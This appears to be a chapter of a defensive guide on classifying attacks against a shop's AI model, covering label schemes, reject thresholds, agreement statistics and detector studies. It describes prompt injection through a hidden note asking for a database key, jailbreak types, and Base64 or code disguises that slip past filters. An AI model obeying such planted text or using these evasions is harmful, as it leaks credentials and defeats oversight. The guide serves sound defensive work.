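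If all five are labelled "unknown", a manager who sees that label rise from 5% to 15% of cases can't tell whether the logs are failing, attackers have found something new, or the labellers need a rule for attacks that combine categories.

The form that asks for "yes", "no" or "can't tell" on each named label separates most of these cases:

- If any label gets a "yes", record that label, even if others get "can't tell".
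- If no label gets a "yes" and at least one gets "can't tell", record "unknown".
- If all four get "no" and it was still an attack, record "other".

Suppose a visitor's message tells the assistant to drop the shop's rules, then breaks off before the request. The labeller marks prompt injection "yes" and credential fishing "can't tell". Labelling the whole attack "unknown" would lose the fact that it included prompt injection.

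This means adding "other" as a sixth label. An organization whose software allows only five labels can keep using "unknown" and record the reason in a separate field.

### How VERIS separates "unknown" from "other"

People who record ordinary security incidents have had to decide when to use "unknown" for years. The Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing (VERIS) is a public scheme for describing incidents, maintained by the US telecoms company Verizon. Its label definitions are in the file *vcdb-labels.json*. For the victim's level of government, "unknown" means the recorder doesn't know the level. "Other" means the recorder knows the level but it isn't on the list, and comes with an instruction to use it sparingly. "NA" means the victim isn't part of any government.

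The schema, *vcdb-merged.json*, has one field for the method of attack and another for whether an incident occurred, which can be confirmed, suspected, near miss or false positive. A third field gives the recorder's confidence. An analyst can therefore record that an attack definitely happened without knowing how it worked.

The camping shop could copy this arrangement but use separate fields for whether an attack is confirmed and whether it succeeded. VERIS combines the two in one field, where a "near miss" is an attack that compromised nothing. When the assistant refuses to hand over the database key, the shop needs to record both that the attempt was confirmed and that it failed.

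VERIS also has a label for partial knowledge. "Backdoor or C2" covers malicious software that gives an attacker remote control when the recorder can't tell which of the two it is. The shop could have a similar label, "data theft, type unclear", for planted text that tells an agent to send out a file that no longer exists, since the file might have held passwords or only product descriptions.

The VERIS schema makes certain fields compulsory, and Verizon's tools include a script that adds "unknown" where a record needs it to be valid. A reader of the finished record therefore can't tell whether someone considered a question and chose "unknown" or nobody looked at it. It is better to leave unexamined questions blank.

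An "unknown" can also be temporary. The Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview*, a guide to VERIS, uses "unknown" for affected assets that are unclear or "not yet known". The shop should set a date to review each "unknown", since a missing log may turn up or a security company may publish an explanation.

In *Schema Actions*, part of a logging format from the British intelligence agency GCHQ, "Unknown" is a last resort for events that no other category describes properly. Many of those events would be "other" in VERIS, so anyone merging records from both sources has to check the definitions first.

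### Chow's reject rule

Software that assigns labels also has to decide when to withhold one. In 1970 the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for a classifier that gives each class a probability, where the penalty is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer and d for withholding an answer.

Suppose the most likely class has probability p. Naming it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is also 1 − p. Withholding costs d whatever the true class is. The classifier should therefore withhold the class when

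1 − p > d, which is the same as p < 1 − d

The value of d depends on the team using the classifier. If an analyst needs 6 minutes to review a withheld case and 20 minutes to correct a wrong label, d is 6/20, or 0.3. The classifier then needs a probability of at least 0.7 to name a class. With four classes, the highest probability is never below 0.25, so there is no reason to withhold a label if d is 0.75 or more.

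Returning "unknown" whenever the top score is below 0.7 works badly for blended attacks. Suppose an attacker hides a line in a product page instructing the assistant to send out the stock database key, and a single-label classifier scores it 0.48 for prompt injection and 0.46 for credential fishing. The classifier returns "unknown" even though both labels are correct, because its scores must add up to 1 and the two labels split the probability.

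A classifier that makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each label doesn't have this problem. It might score the same line 0.95 for injection and 0.92 for credential fishing. Chow's rule then applies to each decision, giving "yes" at 0.7 or above, "no" at 0.3 or below, and "can't tell" in between, so the line keeps both labels.

Mistakes don't all cost the same, though. Missing a case of credential fishing could leave a thief with a working key, while wrongly calling a customer a scraper could lead the shop to suspend an account that pays its bills. If a false alarm costs a and a miss costs m, the same reasoning gives two thresholds:

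- Answer "yes" when p ≥ 1 − d/a.
- Answer "no" when p ≤ d/m.

The table keeps d at 0.3 and uses invented costs.

| Question | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | "No" at or below | "Yes" at or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any label, with equal costs | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Credential fishing | 1 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| Scraping | 5 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.94 |

A message that scores 0.10 for credential fishing would get a "no" if the penalties were equal. With a penalty of 10 for a miss, the expected penalty for that "no" is 10 × 0.10 = 1, which is more than the 0.3 for having a person review the message. The extra safety means more work for the analysts, who would now see every message that scores between 0.03 and 0.70.

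### New attacks with high scores

Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are accurate and that every attack belongs to a class on the list. A single-label classifier with only the four named classes divides all the probability among them, so a score of 0.9 for scraping is conditional on the attack being one of those four.

The flood of enormous requests breaks that assumption. It consists of thousands of automated requests, which makes it more like scraping than like the other three categories, so the classifier might well score it 0.9 for scraping. That score is above the 0.7 threshold, so the flood would not reach the "unknown" pile. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would catch it but also send many ordinary attacks to the analysts.

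Separate yes-or-no questions help less here than with blends. They allow all four scores to be low, which is an improvement. But a classifier that learned to recognise scraping by comparing it with injections and requests for passwords may have learned only that scraping involves a lot of traffic.

Walter Scheirer and colleagues formalised this problem for image recognition in their 2013 paper *Toward Open Set Recognition*. In closed-set recognition, every input belongs to a class the classifier was trained on. In open-set recognition, some inputs belong to none of those classes, and the classifier has to reject them while still recognising the rest.

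A simple classifier treats each item as a point in space and draws a boundary between two classes. Everything on one side gets the same label, including points far from any training example. Scheirer and colleagues called that distant region "open space" and limited how much of it a class could cover by adding a second boundary parallel to the first. Each class then occupied a slab instead of half of all space.

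A classifier therefore needs two checks. A low top score can reveal an attack between known classes, and distance from the training examples can reveal one far from all of them.

### Tests on unseen attack types

Researchers can simulate a new attack by leaving one type of attack out of a detector's training data. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) did this with jailbreaks in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*. They started from public collections with 1,483 jailbreaks and 13,735 ordinary prompts, and trained a version of BERT, a small language model from 2018, to tell the two apart. They then removed one type of jailbreak at a time, retrained the detector and tested it on the missing type.

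| Type hidden during training | What the attacker does | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical appeal | Argues that breaking the rules is the moral choice | 8% |
| Character role play | Asks the model to play a part | 4% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | Asks the model to act as if it were already jailbroken | 4% |
| Superior model | Tells the model to behave like a more powerful one | 0% |
| Sudo mode | Invokes an administrator mode without restrictions | 0% |

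When every type could appear in training, the detector missed 1.7% on average, so a new type was sometimes slightly harder to catch.

The types weren't entirely new, however. The last three in the table belong to a family that Hawkins and colleagues call "privilege escalation", so the detector always had closely related types to learn from. Ethical appeals were the least like the other types, and the detector missed them most often. The researchers had labelled only a small part of the collection by type, including just ten ethical appeals. Classifiers labelled the rest with just over 80% accuracy, and any ethical appeals they missed would have stayed in the training data.

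A month earlier, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, had found much larger drops. They took 100 plainly worded unsafe requests and gave them to LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used filter, which blocked 72%. Then they disguised the same requests in three ways:

- It blocked 50% when a template split each request into pieces for the model to join.
- It blocked 20% when computer code surrounded the request.
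- It blocked 12% when the request was in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits.

The two results are compatible because the studies tested different things. Hawkins and colleagues tested new arguments in ordinary English and excluded random-looking strings and other languages. Yang and colleagues changed the form of the text so much that the filter could recognise little of it.

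Their own detector, AdaptiveGuard, is close to open-set recognition in practice. It converts each prompt into a point and measures the distance to the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt from its training:

distance = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f is the new prompt, μ is the average for one class and Σ describes how much the training prompts vary. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to differences in directions where the training prompts vary a lot. AdaptiveGuard flags the new prompt as unfamiliar if it is further from the nearer average than 99% of the training prompts are.

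Yang and colleagues tested this on 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 plainly worded prompts. They report that it flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, but they later say it correctly flagged 992, which would be 94.5%. Of all the prompts it flagged, 96.8% were jailbreaks.

There are two reasons to expect worse results in use. AdaptiveGuard was trained on 17,176 other jailbreaks as examples of unfamiliar text, so it had already learned roughly what jailbreaks look like. The researchers also limited its ordinary training prompts to under 100 characters, to match the short questions from customers of the toll-road company they were working with. Many jailbreaks are much longer, so the detector may have relied partly on length. If so, it could also mark a camping customer's three paragraphs about a leaking tent as unfamiliar.

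The reported figures imply that AdaptiveGuard wrongly flagged about 33 of the 954 plain prompts, or 3.5%. At that rate, a shop that received 10,000 ordinary messages a day would label about 350 of them "unknown".

AdaptiveGuard can learn from the inputs it flags, and it typically needed only two examples of a new attack to reach its best performance against that attack. But in this experiment Yang and colleagues gave it only jailbreaks that it had flagged correctly. A live system that learned from everything it flagged would also learn to treat unusual customers as attackers, so someone has to review the flagged inputs before the system learns from them.

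### What the jailbreak tests leave out

Both tests are from autumn 2025 and used typed jailbreaks, so their results apply more to some of the five labels than to others, and most to direct prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis include several techniques from jailbreak research in their taxonomy of injections, such as invented personas, bans on refusing and meaningless strings, because attackers use them for both jailbreaking and injection.

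The results probably carry over less well to social engineering. Ethical appeals, which are a form of persuasion, were the type that Hawkins and colleagues' detector missed most often. A false story about a staff review or a polite request for a database key can read like office email, so a check for unfamiliar text may find nothing. Indirect injections pose a different problem, because a few hostile words may sit inside a long and otherwise normal page.

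The tests are almost no help with scraping, because the detectors judged one prompt at a time. A shop could measure how far an account's behaviour is from that of known customers and known scrapers, but these experiments don't show how well that would work.

Neither test measured how often a classifier mislabels a new attack, since the detectors only had to separate attacks from ordinary prompts or unfamiliar text from familiar text. A shop could measure this by removing all cases of one label, such as credential fishing, from training. It could then count how many of those cases the classifier calls "unknown" and how many it confidently labels as something else. The count should exclude cases that also fit another label, such as a request for a key that is also a prompt injection, because the injection label would still be correct.

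### Reviewing the pile

An "unknown" pile is only useful if someone goes through it regularly. The review has four steps:

1. Group the cases, starting with the recorded reason and then looking for shared wording, accounts, web pages or timing.
2. Inspect a few cases from each group, along with some that fit no group.
3. Relabel whatever now fits an existing label, and mark false alarms as such.
4. Check whether any remaining group meets the shop's rule for a new class.

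Software can help with the grouping, but most tools compare texts by subject and would put every message about tents together. Damianakis and Psounis got better groups by instructing the software to represent how a prompt was constructed and ignore what it asked for. Agreement between these groups and the researchers' six classes was about halfway between chance and perfect. That is good enough to suggest which cases to read together, but not to justify labelling a whole group after reading one case.

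Many attacks labelled "unknown" may not be new. Iyer and colleagues reviewed the 161 attacks that a language model couldn't place in their taxonomy. The papers describing them had presented 41 as new, but none of the 41 needed a new category. About 15 were broad terms such as "semantic manipulation", 8 were outside the study's scope, 5 targeted other kinds of system and 5 were evaluation methods. The remaining 8 were borderline, and several of those were known attacks under other names.

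The sorting instructions had one answer for false alarms and another for attacks that fitted no category. Separating them makes a pile of cases much quicker to review.

A review should also sample attacks that already have a label, because new attacks often get existing labels. In Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy, the largest of the 60 catch-all types, for altered images, absorbed 40 attacks that papers had introduced as new. The model was instructed to choose the closest type whenever one captured how the attack worked, so it put most new attacks into existing types. Iyer and colleagues now recommend splitting the altered-image type into four. If the camping shop reviewed only its "unknown" attacks, it could miss a similar build-up under "prompt injection".

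It is hard to say how many new attacks to expect. Iyer and colleagues found that 18.4% of the attack mentions in the papers they studied were of attacks that the paper itself introduced. The rate was 14.7% in the second half of 2024 and 20.4% in the first half of 2026. They call it an apparent rate because their software tended to miss obscure attacks. Papers also mention famous old attacks repeatedly, and when each distinct attack is counted only once, about 45% were new.

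Neither figure predicts how often a team will need another label, because a new attack can fit an existing one. An attack that hides instructions in a newly invented cipher, for example, is still prompt injection.

A large number of "unknown" cases can show that a classification scheme needs attention. The Slovak Ministry of Finance tells its incident handlers that a growing "other" class means the classification must be revised, and GCHQ gives similar advice about heavy use of its "Unknown" category. This advice is sound when attacks don't fit the existing categories. If the growth comes from missing evidence, though, the shop needs better logs, and a new label won't help. The shop should also track the share of cases marked "unknown" as well as the number, because the number will rise whenever the assistant gets more visitors.

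### When to add a class

In PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis require a new class to have, among other things, a new mechanism, three independent sources or incidents and a separate defence. A candidate that works through an existing mechanism becomes a technique or a variant of one.

Most attacks that seem to call for "unknown" fit an existing class. For example, Damianakis and Psounis treat an attack that escalates gradually over many messages as an appeal to earlier commitments. They treat an instruction inside an image as an ordinary instruction delivered in an unusual way.

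PIAtlas has a default class instead of an "unknown" one, so there is no separate set of unclassified attacks to review. An attack that uses a new mechanism could go into the default class without anyone noticing, which is another reason to sample the largest classes.

The five labels don't all describe mechanisms, so the camping shop needs a slightly different rule. It could add a class when no existing label fits, at least three independent incidents have occurred, and the shop would respond to them differently than any existing label suggests. "Independent" should mean different attackers, so forty accounts run by one person count once.

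| Candidate | Does an existing label fit? | Three independent incidents? | A different response? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floods of enormous requests | No | Yes | Yes, limit the size and cost of requests | Add "resource exhaustion" |
| Instructions in an unfamiliar cipher | Yes, prompt injection | Yes | No | Record the cipher as a technique |
| Automated checks for a free model to use | No | Yes | No, the shop ignores them | Keep under "other" |
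| Odd lists of tent names that change prices | Can't tell | No, only one | Can't tell | Keep as "unknown" and investigate |

The threshold of three is arbitrary, and the shop shouldn't wait to reach it before acting. It can block a dangerous new attack on the first day and record the attack as "other" with a name. The rule only determines when that name gets its own line in the statistics.

When the shop adds a class, it should relabel the old cases, which is easy if they already have names. Otherwise its chart will make resource exhaustion look as if it began on the day the shop added the label. If the old records don't have enough detail to relabel, the shop can mark the date of the change on the chart.

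Two classes can also be merged. Damianakis and Psounis would do this if every technique in one could be expressed in the other without changing how it works, or if models turned out to handle both in a single decision. For the shop, the practical test is whether anyone would act differently on the two labels.

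## Checking that different people assign the same labels

Suppose one analyst labels the camping shop's attacks until another takes over in July. If the number of attacks labeled social engineering then doubles, the shop can't tell whether attackers have changed their methods or the new analyst uses the label more freely. It can find out by having both analysts label the same incidents separately, preferably before anyone acts on the counts.

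Anyone who plans to train a classifier needs the same check. If two people labelled the training examples by different rules, the classifier will learn a mixture of both rules, and its test score will partly depend on whose labels are in the test set.

### Agreement beyond chance

In this invented example, two analysts independently read the same 100 incidents and each gave every incident one label. The rows show the first analyst's labels and the columns show the second's.

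| | Injection | Social engineering | Credential fishing | Scraping | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | 40 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Social engineering | 2 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Credential fishing | 0 | 2 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Scraping | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Unknown | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 45 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 100 |

The two analysts gave the same label to the 78 incidents on the diagonal. Their totals for each label can match even when they disagree about individual incidents. Each analyst labeled 20 incidents as social engineering, but only 14 incidents received that label from both.

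Some of the 78 matches could be luck. The first analyst used "prompt injection" for 50% of incidents and the second for 45%, so if they had handed out labels at random in those proportions, both would have used it for 0.50 × 0.45, or 22.5%, of incidents. Adding up the five labels gives the expected agreement:

(0.50 × 0.45) + (0.20 × 0.20) + (0.15 × 0.20) + (0.10 × 0.10) + (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.3075

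Chance would produce about 31 matches, which leaves room for 69 more. The analysts achieved 47 more. Cohen's kappa, introduced in 1960, is the ratio of those two numbers:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.78 − 0.3075) / (1 − 0.3075) ≈ 0.68

On a popular scale, 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement, but the cut-offs are only conventions. The estimate is also rough because it comes from just 100 incidents, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.80. Fleiss' kappa applies the same formula to three or more labellers, using agreement across the whole group. Three annotators in *JailMeter* (2026) reached 0.86 when they judged 100 responses to jailbreak attempts.

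Kappa doesn't show which labels the analysts disagree on, so the full table is worth keeping. Here, 15 of the 22 disagreements are among prompt injection, social engineering and credential fishing, which often occur in the same attack. These analysts may understand the definitions and just need a rule for choosing when more than one label fits.

### Why kappa can mislead for rare labels

Kappa depends on both how common a label is and how well people apply it. Suppose two analysts each spot 90% of credential fishing attempts and wrongly flag 1% of other messages, and their mistakes are independent.

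| Share of messages that are credential fishing | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 2% | 98% | 95% | 0.57 |

Kappa falls when credential fishing is rare, even if the analysts are just as good at labeling it. They agree more often because most messages are easy to label, but the agreement expected by chance rises even faster. A lower kappa for credential fishing than for prompt injection therefore doesn't prove that the definition of credential fishing is worse.

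In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026), two models judged whether a third had recognised an injected claim as manipulation, which happened in about 2% of cases. Their raw agreement was almost perfect, but kappa was only 0.56. Each disagreement lowers kappa more when a label is rare, but kappa can still be high, since two runs of the same model on the same question reached 0.98.

The same thing happens when almost every item has a particular label. Damianakis and Psounis compared a model's labels with a person's on 300 attack templates, nearly all of which counted as instruction manipulation. The model and the person disagreed about that class on one template, which lowered kappa from 1 to 0.92. If only one labeller gives the same answer every time, observed and expected agreement are equal and kappa is zero, as happened in parts of *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms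 described on social media. If both labellers give that same answer every time, kappa is undefined.

Some researchers also use Gwet's AC1, which *ragR* (2026) describes as staying close to raw agreement when one label dominates. AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For a yes-or-no question where a share q of the answers are "yes", the expected agreement under AC1 is 2q(1 − q).

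Kappa and AC1 can give opposite impressions of the same ratings. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a medical dataset in Bangla, two raters each accepted 95% of the question-and-answer pairs, and they agreed on 90.4% of all pairs. Kappa is −0.01 because its formula estimates chance agreement at 90.5%, while AC1 is 0.89 because its formula estimates chance agreement at only 9.5%.

The kappa reflects real disagreement about what to reject. These percentages imply that, out of every 1,000 pairs, each rater rejected 50, but both rejected the same pair only about twice. They agreed on what to accept. A team looking for credential fishing cares most about the rare answer, so a high AC1 could be falsely reassuring. The team should publish four counts: how many incidents both analysts flagged, how many each flagged alone, and how many neither flagged.

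### Comparing sets of labels

When an attack can have several labels, kappa for the whole set treats a near match as a complete miss. Suppose one analyst labels a hidden note as prompt injection, social engineering and credential fishing, and another leaves out social engineering. Two measures give them partial credit:

- **Jaccard** divides the labels they share by all the different labels that either used: 2/3, or about 0.67.
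- **F1** divides twice the shared labels by the total number that the two assigned: (2 × 2)/(3 + 2), or 0.80.

F1 is higher than Jaccard whenever two sets of labels partly overlap, so an F1 from one paper and a Jaccard from another are not directly comparable. Many papers report micro-F1, which adds up the labels across all attacks before dividing.

Neither measure corrects for agreement by chance, so two people who put "prompt injection" on nearly everything will score well on both. To catch this, a team can calculate kappa separately for each label, treating it as a yes-or-no answer. The team should also report how often two people assign exactly the same set of labels, because anyone counting combinations of labels depends on that figure.

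### What published studies have compared

Published agreement figures come from different kinds of comparison. Iyer and colleagues compared two human experts and, separately, two models. Damianakis and Psounis compared a model with one person for PIAtlas. For *AUTOPI* (2026), they compared the labels that three separate calls to one model gave to injections. Ryan, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, had two people label sentences from incident reports with techniques from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks.

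| Study | Labellers | Detailed labels | Broader labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iyer and colleagues | Two people, 115 attacks | 507 types: 70.4%, kappa 0.70 | 24 grid cells: 86.1%, kappa 0.84 |
| Iyer and colleagues | Two models, 200 attacks | 507 types: 63.0% | 24 grid cells: 80.5%; 4 targets: 94.5% |
| Damianakis and Psounis, PIAtlas | One model and one person, 300 templates | 34 techniques: micro-F1 0.92, 56% of sets identical | 6 classes: micro-F1 0.97, 87% of sets identical |
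| Damianakis and Psounis, AUTOPI | Three calls to one model | Sub-techniques: Jaccard 0.84; techniques: 0.90 | 6 classes: Jaccard 0.96 |
| Ryan and colleagues | Two people | 114 techniques: mean kappa 0.68 | Not measured |

The PIAtlas row shows why exact matches matter. The model and the person chose different sets of techniques for 44% of the templates, even though the micro-F1 was 0.92. The person was the paper's first author, who helped invent the classes and so should find them easier to apply than a new analyst would. There was no second person to test this.

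The AUTOPI figures measure only whether a model gives the same labels on repeated calls, and those labels can be consistently wrong. Damianakis and Psounis also checked single calls against a reference for 64 texts and found F1 scores of 0.89 for techniques and 0.95 for classes. One author had settled 120 disputed labels to make that reference, so a mistake shared by every trial call could have gone unnoticed.

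The experts in Iyer and colleagues' study reviewed labels that a model had assigned. Because they started from the same suggestions, they probably agreed with each other more than they would have if they had labelled the attacks from scratch.

Kappa varied a lot around Ryan and colleagues' mean, reaching 0.7 for 65 of the 114 techniques and falling short for the other 49. They calculated that mean after the annotators had relabelled 981 sentences where agreement was low. Their cross-checks covered 195 sentences and then 98, and 27 of the techniques appear only once in the dataset of 2,076 sentences, so the figures for rare techniques can't be very reliable.

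Agreement between models is a poor substitute for checking against people. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used models to judge whether planted instructions had compromised an agent. Three models agreed well with one another, with pairwise kappas of 0.79 to 0.83. But the model used as the main judge reached only 0.53 against a human consensus on a separate sample, and it tended to miss compromises. The three models together reached 0.92.

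### Are broad labels and goals easier?

Every study in the table that measured agreement at two levels of detail found it higher at the broader level. This is partly because two people who choose the same detailed type have also chosen the same broad category, so merging types can never lower raw agreement.

Measures that correct for chance agreement are fairer, and they show the same pattern. Kappa rose from 0.70 to 0.84 for Iyer and colleagues' experts. Damianakis and Psounis report Krippendorff's alpha, which also gives partial credit for overlapping sets of labels, at 0.70 for techniques and 0.89 for classes.

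The evidence that people agree more easily on an attack's goal than on its technique is weaker. Iyer and colleagues' two models disagreed about the target of 11 attacks and the technique of at least 28. Their human experts disagreed about the target of 7 attacks and the technique of at least 9, a very small difference in a sample of 115. The experts also had particular trouble with information disclosure. Credential fishing and much of scraping involve taking information, so the shop shouldn't assume that people will easily agree on these two goal labels.

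Merging labels helps most when it removes a boundary that people find confusing. It would not help two analysts who disagree about whether a user can commit prompt injection. They disagree about what counts as prompt injection at all, so they need a better definition of it.

### Writing a labelling guide

A guide should give each label a definition, at least one counter-example that looks similar, and the evidence a labeller must record. The camping shop's guide might begin like this:

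| Label | Use it when | Don't use it when | Evidence to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | An attacker's text tries to override an operator's or user's instruction | A supplier's email tells customers to disregard last week's price list | The overriding words and the instruction they contradict |
| Scraping | Someone systematically collects outputs or data against the shop's terms | A price-comparison site collects every price with permission | The accounts, the number of requests and the term broken |
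| Social engineering | Someone uses deception or pressure to get compliance | A customer truthfully says she leaves tomorrow and asks for fast delivery | The false claim or threat, and how the labeller checked it |
| Credential fishing | Someone seeks a credential they have no right to | A customer asks how to reset her own password | The words that identify the credential, and where it would go |
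| Unknown | The labeller has looked and can't determine the class | Nobody has read the log yet | What is missing |

Where possible, the evidence for a label should be a quotation. If two analysts disagree, their quotations show whether one of them missed a line or they read the same line differently. Damianakis and Psounis required their PIAtlas labelling model to quote the words behind every label, and more than 99.5% of the quotations appeared word for word in the text. The model therefore invented little or none of its evidence, but a real quotation can still be used to support the wrong label.

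The guide should also state how specific a label should be. In 29 of the 34 attacks that Iyer and colleagues' experts assigned to different types, one expert accepted the model's label and the other proposed a more specific one from the same branch. One sentence telling the experts to choose the most specific type that fits might have prevented most of these disagreements.

Two people should then label the same sample without seeing each other's answers. A random sample may contain too few rare attacks. If 2% of messages are credential fishing, 200 messages will include about four. Damianakis and Psounis added 50 templates from less common classes to their sample of 300 and weighted the results to represent the full set. The shop could do the same, but it should also include messages that no filter flagged, or it won't find attacks that every filter missed.

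### Practice and adjudication

Practice with clear examples can improve agreement a lot. *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied text that attackers send to websites. Three security specialists scored explanations of what each attack was meant to do. The study measured their agreement with weighted kappa, which treats a small difference on a rating scale as less serious than a large one.

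| Stage | Weighted kappa for intent |
|---|---|
| Separate scoring | 0.22–0.41 |
| Scoring again with fixed reference points for each part of the score | 0.53–0.65 |
| After feedback and discussion | 0.93–0.97 |

The rise to 0.53–0.65 is the useful result. Some of it may come from seeing the same attacks twice, so a shop that tries this should measure the gain on new cases. The gain may also be different for the five labels, which are not points on a scale. Sun and colleagues say the final figures show only that the specialists had converged, and they rely instead on a fourth expert who checked 200 entries. That expert's scores for intent had an intraclass correlation of 0.85 with the agreed ones. (This measures agreement between numerical scores, with 1 as perfect.)

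The shop should likewise calculate agreement before the analysts discuss their answers. A third person can then adjudicate the disagreements, seeing both analysts' quotations but not their names. If one analyst overlooked a line, the adjudicator corrects the label. If the guide allowed both answers, the adjudicator chooses one, adds the case to the guide as an example and has someone relabel similar earlier cases. If the evidence supports neither answer, the label should be "can't tell", even if one analyst argues more confidently.

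Discussion won't settle every disagreement. After discussion, Iyer and colleagues' experts put 103 of 115 attacks in the same cell, up from 99. Discussion can also lead analysts to agree on a bad rule, and the rule they used to settle some cases is probably what kept data theft from showing up in their grid. The shop should keep both analysts' original labels next to the adjudicated one, so that it can reopen cases if the rule that settled them turns out to be wrong.

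Analysts can start to apply labels differently even after agreeing well in a first check. The team can test for this every few months by mixing some old incidents into the queue, with the earlier labels hidden, and comparing the new labels with the old ones.

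## Building and testing an automatic classifier

An automatic classifier can score every conversation at a busy shop, where analysts can read only a small share. Most published detectors report only whether a text is an attack, and a few name the type. None produces the five labels directly, so the camping shop would have to build a pipeline around one or more detectors.

### From a log entry to a label

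In this example, the assistant fetches the tent maker's page with the hidden note, a request for the stock database key written as if it came from the IT department.

1. The shop's software records each event: the customer's message, the fetched page, any tool calls and the reply. It stores the time, the account and the origin of every piece of text, and it masks real credentials.
2. It joins events into sessions, sessions into accounts, and accounts into groups if there is evidence that they are connected. The customer's innocent question and the hostile page now belong to one session.
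3. It extracts features, the measurable properties that a detector uses. Here they include the text's origin (a supplier's page), the item it asks for (a key) and the destination (an address the shop has never used).
4. It scores each of the four named labels separately. The session might get 0.95 for prompt injection, 0.92 for credential fishing, 0.40 for social engineering and 0.01 for scraping.
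5. The reject rule turns each score into "yes", "no" or "can't tell". Injection and credential fishing get "yes", scraping gets "no" and social engineering gets "can't tell".
6. An analyst receives the session, asks the IT department whether it sent the note, and changes social engineering to "yes". The corrected record becomes a training example.

The pipeline should also count a missing score as "can't tell". In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), one detector's answers were sometimes cut off, especially on attacks. The software counted these answers as "benign", and the share of attacks caught fell to 55%.

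### Features for each label

| Label | Useful features | What the detector has to see |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The words, who wrote them, whether people can see them, and the instruction they contradict | Each piece of text, with its origin |
| Scraping | Request rate, repeated templates, share of the catalogue covered, shared payment details and timing | An account or a group of accounts |
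| Social engineering | Claims of authority or earlier agreement, deadlines, threats, and whether the shop's records support the claims | The whole session |
| Credential fishing | The item requested, the requester's right to it, and where it would go | The session and its tool calls |

Where a text comes from matters when detecting injection, because many harmless texts also give instructions. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) tested Prompt-Guard-86M, a small detector from Meta, on texts without the user's question. Prompt-Guard caught 90% of the attacks but also flagged 69% of the harmless texts, such as documentation and how-to guides. The paper's own detector, which also received the context, caught about 99% of the attacks and flagged fewer than 4% of the harmless texts.

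Giving the classifier the assistant's reply along with the request also helps it detect attacks. *Verifying Intent and Harm* (Thota, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of a detector using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines recall (the share of attacks caught) with precision (the share of alarms that are correct). For prompt injection, F1 was 0.85 with the request alone, 0.81 with the reply alone and 0.93 with both.

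For social engineering, the most useful features come from outside the conversation. If the software can look up a delivery record or a staff list, it matters much less whether input filters can spot a well-told lie, which OpenAI doubts. The system built by Thota and colleagues is unsuitable for detecting scraping because it keeps no memory between sessions, so it couldn't connect the forty accounts copying the catalogue.

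### Four kinds of detector

Keyword rules are the simplest kind of classifier. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes a set that flags any text containing a phrase meant to override instructions, an attempt to extract the system prompt, role play or signs of encoding. Rules like these need very little computing power, but like Khodayari and colleagues' phrase search of the web, they flag harmless text and miss disguised attacks. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) found that input filtering was the weakest of five defences for small open models. With the filter on, one model still complied with about 42% of the attacks. Keyword rules work better for items with a fixed format, such as many API keys.

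The second kind uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Ayub and Majumdar (2024), in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, converted 467,057 prompts into embeddings and trained simple classifiers on them. The best was a random forest, in which many decision trees vote. Its AUC was 0.764, meaning that a randomly chosen attack had about a 76% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. (Guessing gives 0.5.)

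The paper also reports an F1 of 0.868, which is less impressive than it looks because about 76% of the prompts were harmless. A program that called every prompt harmless would have an F1 of 0.87 on the harmless class. One existing detector in the comparison had an F1 of 0.860 even though its AUC was exactly 0.5, which is no better than chance. This work is now mainly of historical interest, although embeddings can still find close copies of known attacks with little compute.

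The third kind is a small language model fine-tuned for this job. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) presents a family of them. The larger Opir models take a text and a list of possible labels as input and score each label separately, so one attack can get several labels. On a text of 1,024 tokens, the largest Opir model takes about 26 milliseconds and the fastest about 9, compared with 72 to 309 for the bigger guardrail models in the same test.

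The largest Opir model had an average macro F1 (the unweighted mean of each class's F1) of 0.80 on 12 tests of telling safe text from unsafe text. On the one jailbreak test, it scored 0.66 and the fastest model scored 0.04. When the largest model had to name the category, its average accuracy was 0.54. A shop could use such a model to find suspicious messages, but it shouldn't rely on the categories the model assigns without first testing the model on the shop's own cases.

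The fourth kind is a large model that receives the definitions and the whole session and must quote evidence for each label. Software can check that the quotation appears in the text, and a reviewer can quickly see what the model relied on. The PIAtlas labelling model worked this way and its labels closely matched a person's, but it received only texts already known to be attacks.

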